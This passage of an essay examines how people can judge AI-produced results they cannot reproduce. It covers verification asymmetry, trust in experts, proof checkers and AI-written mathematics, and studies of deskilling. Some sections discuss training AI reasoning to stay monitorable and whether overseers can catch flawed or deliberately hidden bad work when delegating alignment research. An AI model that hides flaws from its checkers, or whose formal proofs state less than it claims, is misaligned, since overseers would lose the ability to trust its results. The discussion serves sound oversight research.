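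In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose a reward that needs no judge of good behaviour. It favours reasoning that has high mutual information with the model's output, so reading the reasoning greatly reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. For example, if a model gives two answers equally often, the reader starts with one bit of uncertainty, and reasoning that always reveals which answer is coming removes all of it. They tested the reward on three models whose reasoning had become less informative because of other training, and monitoring improved in all three.

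Someone who wants to question a result needs more from the AI's reasoning than a way to predict the answer. If the reasoning contained only "8 percentage points", the official could predict the answer perfectly but would learn nothing about the 100 trainees.

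## Must you be able to do the work to judge it?

The labour official may have neither the time nor the training to follow the agent's steps. She wouldn't need to follow them if she could judge the finished result directly, as people often do. A restaurant critic can tell that a sauce has curdled without being able to make a better one, and a homeowner can tell that a roof leaks without being able to build one. If judging work generally takes less ability than doing it, people can hand over the steps and still control which results they accept.

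### When checking is easy

Some tasks are far easier to check than to do. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as an example. Solving one can mean trying many candidates, but checking a solution takes only a quick look at each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, explains a more extreme case, factorisation. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes together, a computer can confirm a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding the primes from their product is practically impossible.

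An unreliable AI does little harm on such tasks. If it solves a puzzle one time in ten and each check takes a minute, its user will find a right answer after ten minutes of checking on average, without knowing anything about how the AI works. Unlike the ledger match the manager relied on in the rebate example, this kind of check rejects every wrong answer.

Wei's other example is a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write although people can quickly see whether it works. A visitor would notice if the photos failed to load but can't see whether the site stores passwords safely, so only part of the engineers' work is easy to check.

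Another argument for handing over steps is that thought is scarce. In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead attacked the copybook advice to think about what one is doing. He argued that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which are limited in number, need fresh horses and belong only at decisive moments. His example was Arabic numerals. Before their introduction, dividing whole numbers took rare mathematical ability, and he thought a Greek mathematician would have been astonished that the whole population of Western Europe could divide large ones.

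Whitehead was right about division. A pupil who divides without thinking uses a method that mathematicians have shown to work for every pair of numbers, and she can check the answer by multiplying back. But the labour office's agent chose its method for one set of files, and nobody had worked out beforehand whether counting untraced people as employed would suit those files.

### Trusting people who know more

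People could not check most of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer. He also believes that relativity is correct, although he can't follow the mathematics. He argues that such beliefs can be rational, because if B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons for a belief, B has good reasons to hold it too. B may know, for instance, that A has studied the question for years, and this can be enough even if B could not have done the research or understood A's evidence.

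Hardwig goes further and argues that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. Someone who tried to do so on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs, because nobody has time to learn enough. A patient whose doctors disagree has a hard problem, but Hardwig thinks he should not solve it by reading up and diagnosing himself. Scientists depend on each other's expertise in the same way. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts this interdependence but rejects Hardwig's claim that B's reasons are not evidence for the belief itself.

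The patient still has to choose a doctor. Hardwig admits that he could spot only the more obvious quacks by asking the right questions, and that to confirm a suspicion about his own doctor he would generally have to know what doctors know. He can ask other physicians, but then he is relying on their expertise. Asking colleagues works reasonably well in medicine, where they see each other's results over many years.

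Hardwig also says that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. The official might trust the company that sold her the agent, and the company might trust the agent's scores on standard tests, but neither she nor the company has looked at the records of the 100 untraced trainees. Perhaps the chain could end with the agent itself, but she would then need a reason to think it had examined those records carefully, and its confident paragraph doesn't give her one.

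If experts also defer, their agreement is weaker evidence. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that experts, unlike lay people, should still evaluate the evidence in their field for themselves. Ten doctors who have each examined a patient and agree on a diagnosis are much better evidence than one doctor and nine who took her word for it. If the city's three statisticians all accept the 8-point figure because the same model produced it, the official gains no further evidence by asking the second and third.

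### The dispute over delegating research

Paul Christiano and John Wentworth both work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They disagree about whether people could successfully delegate alignment research to AI, largely because they disagree about how hard it is to check work.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth gave a case where producing something is easier than checking it. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, since a program that does nothing stops immediately. But no general method can determine whether any given program stops. He concluded that checking is easier than producing among problems that are easy to check, which is a much weaker claim than the general one.

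Christiano replied that someone who delegates can refuse work that is hard to check. If he asks for a program that stops and gets one he can't understand, he can reject it and ask for another. He thought people's intuitions came from ordinary experience, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

An answer can be much easier to check when the right information comes with it, as another participant's example shows. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes, but a person who receives only the product would have to factor it to be sure that it has exactly two prime factors. If the sender includes the primes, the check is quick. An agent could likewise make its figure much easier to check by attaching the list of untraced trainees.

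Wentworth answered that checking becomes hard when someone is trying to get bad work past the checker, because the checker then has to be ready for anything. In his view, reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If a missed problem meant a death sentence, he expected almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would then be competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

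Christiano also distinguished finding a flaw from confirming one. A security hole may be extremely hard to find, but once someone points it out, others can usually confirm it, if necessary by carrying out the attack. People could therefore have AI systems look for flaws in other systems' work. In the programming experiment described earlier, only 1 of 12 people fixed the code that merged back-to-back classes, but most of the 12 could probably have confirmed the fault if someone had told them to enter one class ending at ten and another starting at ten.

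Another participant objected that confirming the flaws an AI reports doesn't show that none remain. Wentworth added that people would mostly miss flaws that are hard to notice, so having seen few is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. Christiano thought people could test this, for example by having programmers hide attacks in code and seeing how long others take to recognise them. In the entries he had looked at from one such contest, lay people could fairly easily recognise the attack once someone had pointed it out.

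Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), using his own refrigerator, keyboard and other household goods as examples. He expects that if he researched almost any of them in depth, he would find avoidable flaws that he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Makers have little incentive to fix what buyers don't notice. He expects the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI, where "the delegator's incompetence is a major bottleneck".

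Hidden flaws don't by themselves make delegation a mistake, since a flawed refrigerator is still far better than one its owner could build. They matter more when the buyer has a good alternative or when a single flaw can ruin the result. In the official's case, a competent analyst might have been available nearby, and the treatment of 100 people was enough to turn a negative effect into a positive one.

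Wentworth also imagines outsourcing part of an app. Software can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but he thinks that writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the program, and that the customer may not understand what they want well enough to write one.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics ought to be the easiest field in which to accept results without understanding them, because a computer can check every step. People and AI systems can write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in a programming language called Lean. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean* that people can also export a proof and check it independently. Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that recent AI now lets mathematicians verify their own papers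 in Lean.

The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no mathematician can personally verify every result. Lean also lets strangers build a proof together. In Hardwig's terms, B, who relies on a result, no longer needs a high opinion of A, who produced it.

The people who formalise a proof don't need to understand all of it either. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze still had small doubts about one of his own theorems and challenged others to check it by computer. According to de Moura, a team led by Johan Commelin verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

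On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that reported progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

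About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, explains that before drawing conclusions from such code, readers first have to establish that the statement in the code matches the theorem in the paper.

Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The obvious way to write this in Lean is to say that no natural numbers solve the equation, but that statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed without any warning, and would only reject attempts to prove it. Anyone who knows Lean well could spot the mistake by reading the code.

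A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone typed conditions that no number can meet, such as n being both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be true because it covers no cases. Lean's kernel would correctly accept a very short proof of it, but anyone who announced that Lean had checked Fermat's Last Theorem would be wrong.

Some of OpenAI's code proves less than readers might assume. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Xena calls an impressive achievement in its own right.

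Comparing the two statements can take a lot of work. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond the standard library just to state the conjecture. The AI company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

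Buzzard considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the code had defined one of the exceptional groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the statement false and a proof impossible. But a proof could still exist if a mistake had weakened the theorem, for example by defining "simple" too narrowly.

Someone also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he couldn't say anything about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. The kernel can have faults too. Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept a proof of something false. Independent checking programs reduce this risk, but they don't help if the statement itself is wrong, because they would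 all check the same statement.

A formal proof would leave the labour official with the same task. It could show that the analysis code does exactly what its specification requires, even if the specification wrongly counts people as employed whenever they aren't recorded as jobless. Someone would still have to read the specification and object to that rule.

### What people want from a proof

Long before Lean, mathematicians argued about proofs that nobody can read. The four-colour theorem is the claim that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries match. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that people could read, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a flaw. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem with a computer, which checked well over a thousand configurations, more than anyone could have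 worked through by hand.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Until then, a mathematician could survey a proof and be convinced by it, but part of this one rested on evidence that a machine had worked properly, the kind of evidence experimental scientists use. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought that appealing to a computer has the same form, though people have better grounds for trusting computers.

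Those grounds improved in 2005, when Georges Gonthier checked the whole proof with a proof assistant. Anyone who doubts it now has to doubt a small checking program or the statement of the theorem. The proof is still too long for anyone to take in, but being able to follow an argument doesn't guarantee that it is correct. People could read Kempe's proof, and it was wrong.

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that people wanted to understand why the theorem was true as well as know that it was. He thought the controversy came from this desire and had little to do with doubt about the theorem. He described mathematicians' work as advancing human understanding of mathematics, and proofs as one way to do that.

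Thurston gave an example from his own career. As a young man, he proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, people were leaving the field, although many interesting questions remained. Thurston thought he had presented his results in a way that conveyed little of how he thought about the subject. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching his way of thinking, and others built on it. This is one man's account of his own influence, but the problem he described arose with correct theorems proved by a human.

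Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, describe something similar today. After the company Math, Inc. produced Lean code for results on packing spheres, the mathematicians already working on the project found it easier to throw the code away than to clean it up. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, came with a Lean proof. There is little doubt that the solution is correct, but the version in ordinary language is "mostly incomprehensible". OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in geometry was better received, and the community has built on it. Avigad and colleagues consider that disproof well done. They want far more mathematics formalised, in a form that people can use, and don't object to AI proofs as such.

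The Jacobian conjecture shows what understanding adds once a result is certain. The conjecture was that any map that uses polynomial formulas to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length is reversible overall if it is reversible near every point. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X a counterexample found with Claude Fable. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes the post as very casual.

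The counterexample sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same place, so nobody could recover the input from the output. Anyone can check this by hand. The last of its three formulas, 2x − 3x²y − x³z, gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 at the second point, and it also gives 0 at the other two. Calculating a single determinant, which is always −2, shows that the map is reversible near every point. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

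A day later, the mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. He called the verification extremely quick but said the formulas looked like a "massive miracle". The determinant could have had about 1,300 terms besides the constant, and they all cancelled. He wanted an explanation with as few miracles as possible.

Tao started from a map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to give a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three different linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three inputs give the same output, just as 30 is 2 × 15, 3 × 10 and 5 × 6. But if the linear polynomial shares no root with the quadratic, you can still tell which factor was which after a small change to the inputs, so the map is reversible near any such point.

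This map has too many dimensions to be a counterexample as it stands. Tao showed that a carefully chosen slice of it is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and recovered the AI's formulas up to simple changes of variable. He could verify that step by calculation but had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for why it works. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, used another approach to explain which terms appear in the formulas, but did not explain their coefficients.

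The quick check had already shown that the conjecture was false. After reading Tao's explanation, a mathematician could also say why three points collide and which parts of the construction might change. She would need to know this to look for a similar example in two dimensions, where the conjecture was still open when Tao wrote. Tao used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations, so handing over some steps did not stop him from understanding the result.

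### When a reliable process is enough

Philosophers have discussed the same problem with computer simulations. Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person when she doesn't know everything about it that matters to whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque when she could never know all of this, given the kind of creature she is. Reading Anthropic's 13-million-line proof once, at ten seconds a line, would take a person about 18 working years. The labour office's figure is opaque only because nobody has looked, and an analyst might find the 100 blank records within an hour.

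In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that people can be justified in trusting an opaque process. Their view, computational reliabilism, builds on the older idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. They give four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable, none of which requires anyone to follow every step: tests of the program and of how well it matches the world, checks that its results hold when the assumptions vary, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

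This is a sensible account of why people trust weather forecasts, which are checked against the weather every day. It is harder to apply to the official's agent, because it is unclear which record counts. Suppose the agent has done 1,000 analyses, 950 with complete data and 50 with gaps, and got 98 percent of the first group right and 60 percent of the second. Its overall record is 96 percent, but the official's file has gaps, so the relevant figure is 60 percent. Philosophers call the question of which record to use the generality problem. She can choose the right one only if she knows about the gaps, which she would learn from the steps. The record also exists only if somebody found out which of the 1,000 analyses were right.

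Reliability is a reason to believe a result, but Alison Hills argues that understanding why something is so requires more, including the ability to follow an explanation, put it in one's own words and draw the right conclusion in a similar but different case. On this account, testimony can pass on facts but not abilities. If the agent tells the official that the course worked because it taught welding, she may believe it and still be unable to say whether the course would work in a district with no factories.

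Other philosophers think that being told can be enough for understanding when the listener already has the right background. An experienced labour economist who hears that 100 trainees were missing, and that the agent counted them as employed, can see at once what follows. This doesn't conflict much with Hills, since the economist already had the ability and needed only the facts. It suggests that the same account from an AI will help some readers understand the result but give others only information.

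In 2019, Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, wrote about "intellectual debt", which people take on when they use something that works before anyone knows why, and which they clear when someone explains it. This debt has long been common in medicine. Aspirin, for example, came into use in the 1890s, and scientists took most of a century to work out how it acts. Zittrain worried that machine learning would greatly increase the debt and that systems nobody understands would interact. He recalled two booksellers whose pricing programs each followed a simple rule but responded to each other until a used book about flies cost more than a million dollars on Amazon.

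The debt can be worth taking on. People with headaches gained nothing by waiting for the biochemistry, and Tao worked out most of the missing explanation for the Jacobian counterexample in a day. Stevance writes in *Computers can help us to do science* that she would need a year to compare by eye the images one sky survey takes in a night. She uses software because the stellar explosions she studies fade within days or weeks. But she says "AI can help me do the science but it can't understand it for me", so she advises scientists to use the simplest tool that works and then try to make it fail.

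### Three questions to ask about a result

A person who can't do the work can still ask whether there is an independent check, whether that check covers what she intended, and whether anyone will reuse the result under new conditions. A check is independent if the mistake that spoiled the result would not also spoil the check. The answers differ a good deal between the examples:

| Result | Is there an independent check? | Does it cover what was intended? | Will anyone reuse it under new conditions? |
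| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A solved sudoku | Yes, the rules | Yes | No |
| The Jacobian counterexample | Yes, a short calculation and proof assistants | Yes | Yes, in work on two dimensions |
| OpenAI's manuscript on Lech's conjecture | Yes, Lean | Only for a corollary | Probably |
| The 8-point figure | No | No | Yes, for younger applicants or another district |

If the answers are yes, yes and no, as they are for the sudoku, she can accept the result without understanding how the AI reached it. If the check is sound but people will build on the result, she can accept it now, but someone should work out why it holds before others extend it. If the check covers only part of what she wanted, she should rely on that part and treat the rest as unchecked.

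The 8-point figure fails on all three counts, so either the official or an analyst she trusts has to look at the steps. If the council were using the figure only to decide which of two brochures to print, she could reasonably skip this, because a wrong answer would do little harm.

The second question is the hardest for a non-expert. She has to know that records can be matched to the wrong people to see that checking the row count doesn't cover this. She doesn't need to be able to write the code that joins two files, but people usually learn about such failures by doing the work or watching someone else do it. Someone who has always received finished tables may never think to ask whether the records were matched correctly.

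## Does relying on finished results weaken the skill needed to judge them?

The worry that people who rely on finished results become worse at judging them amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. People judge results with skill that they built by doing similar work.
2. That skill fades without practice, and it never forms in people who had no practice to begin with.
3. Delegation takes the practice away.
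4. Delegation therefore weakens people's ability to judge results.

Each of the three premises can hold to a greater or lesser degree. Some work is easy to judge without being able to do it. For example, someone who can't make a sauce can still see that it has curdled. Some skills last for decades with hardly any practice. An official who hands over the coding may spend the afternoon reading about how other cities evaluate their courses, which is also practice. So the argument can't show how large the effect is, or whether it occurs at all in a given job.

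### From control rooms to code

Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic version of the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated systems. Designers automate what they can and leave a human operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day, because something has already gone wrong. Yet the operator has had little practice, since she has spent most of her time watching. Bainbridge also noticed that the operators of her time had learned by running plants by hand. The automated plants depended on that experience, which later generations of operators would not have.

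Someone who receives a report from an AI has to decide whether it is right. Anthropic's 2025 study of its own staff described a similar problem in coding, which it called the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose if they use it too much. One engineer worried more about being unable to supervise Claude than about losing the skills for their own sake.

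Another described how the practice disappears. Someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant, and learns how the whole system works in the process. Claude can take her straight to the fault, so she sees much less of the system.

Other staff were relaxed. One said their skills were certainly atrophying but could come back if needed, and another doubted that coding would ever return to the way it was. The second reply is a reasonable answer to the fear of being unable to write code, but not to the worry about supervision, because someone may still have to judge code long after people have stopped writing it.

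### Deskilling and never-skilling

Suppose a labour economist evaluated training programmes by hand for ten years and then let an AI agent do it for five. If she no longer thinks to ask about trainees missing from the data, that is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. If a recruit who joined after the agent took over the work never learned to ask, that is never-skilling. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on overlooked AI risks, treats deskilling as gradual, so the economist might still sometimes ask about missing trainees even as her skill declines.

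Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling. A researcher can find deskilling by testing the economist twice, but the recruit's scores may rise every year and still end up well below what they would have been without AI. Detecting that shortfall requires a similar recruit who learned without AI, and many offices may soon have none. The economist may also sense that she is rusty, while the recruit has no memory of being more skilled.

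Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) applies Bainbridge's point about later generations to office work. It argues that today's productivity gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgment before AI, and that firms now hire fewer of the juniors who would once have learned by doing routine work. If so, today's experts could keep checking AI output well for years while the number of people able to replace them shrinks. This is a forecast, and the measurements so far cover much shorter periods.

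### Experts who stopped practising

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy clinics in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using AI routinely. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the change and 22.4 percent after.

The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the objections raised to the study. The patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study covered only 19 doctors and didn't report withdrawal times, which is how long a doctor spends looking while drawing the instrument out. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall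 significantly.

The difference in patients could explain part of the drop, but it would have to be large to explain all of it. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 35 percent of older patients and 20 percent of younger ones. The share of older patients would have to fall from 56 to 16 percent to explain the whole drop. Several smaller differences could add up to the same effect, though. A real loss of skill should probably also have shown in the other two measures, although with so few doctors, the study could have missed a modest decline in either.

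If the loss is real, it affects doctors' ability to check the software as well as their ability to work without it. A doctor can notice a growth the software failed to mark only by finding it herself, which is the skill the study measured. Patients could still be better off overall wherever the software stays on. In the colonoscopy trial described earlier, AI support raised detection by 14 percentage points, more than twice the drop in Poland.

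*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, describes an accounting firm that had long relied on a program to handle fixed assets, such as buildings and machines that lose value over time. After the firm gave up the program, its accountants found that they had lost much of the skill needed to do the work themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the program was running. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues say that the accountants' assessment of the program's output had suffered too. The study covers only one firm, and nobody had tested the accountants before they began relying on the program.

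Surveys cover far more people but can't show that anyone has lost a skill. *Brainrot* describes one with more than 600 participants in which people who depended more on AI tools had weaker critical thinking. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that evidence of this kind only compares different people at one moment. People who dislike working through problems may simply use AI more.

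*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* sums up the evidence from the field as one contested observational study, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings.

### Practising with the answers at hand

Experiments on learning are stronger, because researchers can randomly assign who gets the AI. In one of the largest, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better than students without AI on the practice problems, but 17 percent worse on a later exam without AI. Other students used the same model as a guided tutor that gave hints and held back the solutions. Their practice scores rose by 127 percent, with no detectable harm on the exam. Fan considers this a sign,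 but not proof, that good design can prevent the damage.

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both groups were learning faster. The guided tutor used the same model as the chatbot, so access to AI alone didn't cause the harm.

Much shorter exposure can lower scores too. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, each lasting about a quarter of an hour. Some participants had GPT-5 beside the problems and could get a full answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems:

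| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved by those who never had it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first gap is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems or failed an attention check. That removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, presumably because the AI had helped some weak solvers get three right. In the second version, they selected people using a test taken before the AI was introduced, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

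In that second version, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent. This gap can't simply be attributed to asking for answers, because people who had the AI available and ignored it solved 89 percent, well above the 77 percent in the group that never had it. An unused chatbot can hardly have taught them anything, so the people who chose each approach must have differed, even though their scores on the first test were similar.

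People don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes, but the participants who had AI had practised less, and some had become less willing to try. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20 percent of the final problems, compared with 11 percent for those who had worked alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. Participants earned nothing extra for right answers and took the final test immediately, so the drop might be smaller when more is at stake, and it might not last until the next day. A loss of patience would still matter for checking, since the programmers who caught silent defects in the earlier experiment had spent almost twice as long on the task as those who missed them.

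*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder effect with logic puzzles. Its 124 participants used five clues to put six objects in order, and some could give up a few points to have the AI reveal one object's position. When everyone later worked without help, accuracy was the same in all groups. People who had been able to get help for fewer points took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who had never had it. Those who had to give up almost twice as many points asked for less help and were no slower afterwards.

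### What programmers miss when the code works first time

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested a situation closer to ordinary work. In the study, 52 programmers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used, which lets a program do several things at once. Half could ask a chatbot that could write the full solution. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, those who had used the chatbot scored about 50 percent and the others about 67 percent. The chatbot hadn't made people significantly faster at the tasks.

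Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the chatbot users by what they had done:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
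| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The programmers who left the checking to AI were the slowest and learned the least. But the groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who were already lost may have asked for more fixes.

The recordings also show that the median programmer without AI ran into three errors, while the median chatbot user ran into one. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and programmers had to learn what they had got wrong to get past them. The gap between the groups was widest on debugging questions, in which people had to find and explain a fault. So the programmers who had made the mistakes themselves seem to have become better at spotting them.

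Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, because people who use them don't even have to work out what to ask. That is plausible, but their experiment tested only a chatbot. It and the other experiments described here tested help with single problems, not the effects of receiving finished projects for years.

### Years of practice on a programming site

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for a pattern that AI use would tend to leave: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after a failure.

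Among ordinary users, those who showed the pattern one standard deviation more strongly tended to gain about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, when the average gain was about 300. (A standard deviation measures how widely people differ.) There was no clear link among users who had competed in two international contests that forbid AI. Among recent entrants who reached the university contest, a larger shift towards the pattern went with higher team scores. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds eliminated people who let AI replace their practice and kept those who used it to practise more.

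The ordinary users' ratings grew more slowly, which would be a mild form of never-skilling rather than a loss of skill. Even that is uncertain, because the pattern may have other causes. Practice habits had begun to change before ChatGPT, and the difference between newer and older users was largest on problems that AI handles poorly. Codeforces contests are also unsupervised, so a rating may partly reflect how well someone uses AI during the contest.

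### When people do better after using AI

Some experiments suggest the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those allowed to use AI scored 63.5 percent and the others 56.3 percent, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, which would lift an average student to about the 61st percentile. A week later, they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead, although a gap that large could arise by chance about 7 percent of the time.

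Students in the AI group were also more likely to break the rules on the first test. Leaving out the rule-breakers reduces the immediate gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how Contractor and Reyes identified them. Nobody broke the rules a week later.

The benefit seems to have depended on what the students asked for. Most asked the AI to explain things, and they stayed ahead. The few who had it write for them, probably fewer than ten students, submitted much better essays in the first session, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of students who had never had AI.

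The instructions probably explain much of why these undergraduates learned more with AI while the programmers learned less. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and rewarded right answers with lottery tickets. Students also had the same amount of time with or without AI, and those with AI spent slightly more of it reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone the same. Most workplaces are more like Shen and Tamkin's experiment, since employers usually ask employees to produce a result rather than to learn from it.

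Another study fits this explanation. Contractor and Reyes cite research on Chinese secondary-school students in which the loss in exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on their homework as other students scored equally well in the exam.

Other studies have found gains like the undergraduates'. Contractor and Reyes averaged 14 other studies of AI and learning and found a benefit of 0.19 standard deviations. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), AI tools designed by instructors raised scores, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, by 0.32 standard deviations. But Fan also describes a trial with 120 students in which those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

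People can also learn on the job from an AI that does part of the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 customer-support workers whose software began suggesting replies. According to The Slow Panic's *The Apprenticeship Cliff*, productivity rose by about 15 percent, and assisted workers with two months' experience performed about as well as unassisted workers with more than six. When the system went down, the workers kept some of the improvement. They could send, edit or ignore each suggestion, so they had spent their days judging whether possible replies were good enough.

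In experiments on writing cover letters, participants who only read a letter revised by an AI improved their own writing as much as those who practised with the AI. In a separate comparison, access to the AI helped more than personal feedback from experienced human editors.

This finding contradicts the premise that skill comes only from doing the work, but it may not extend far beyond writing. Much of what makes a cover letter good is visible on the page, so a reader can imitate it. The labour official could learn to write a confident paragraph about employment effects by reading a hundred of them, but she would not learn from them to ask about the missing trainees.

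### Who gains when experts and beginners use the same tool

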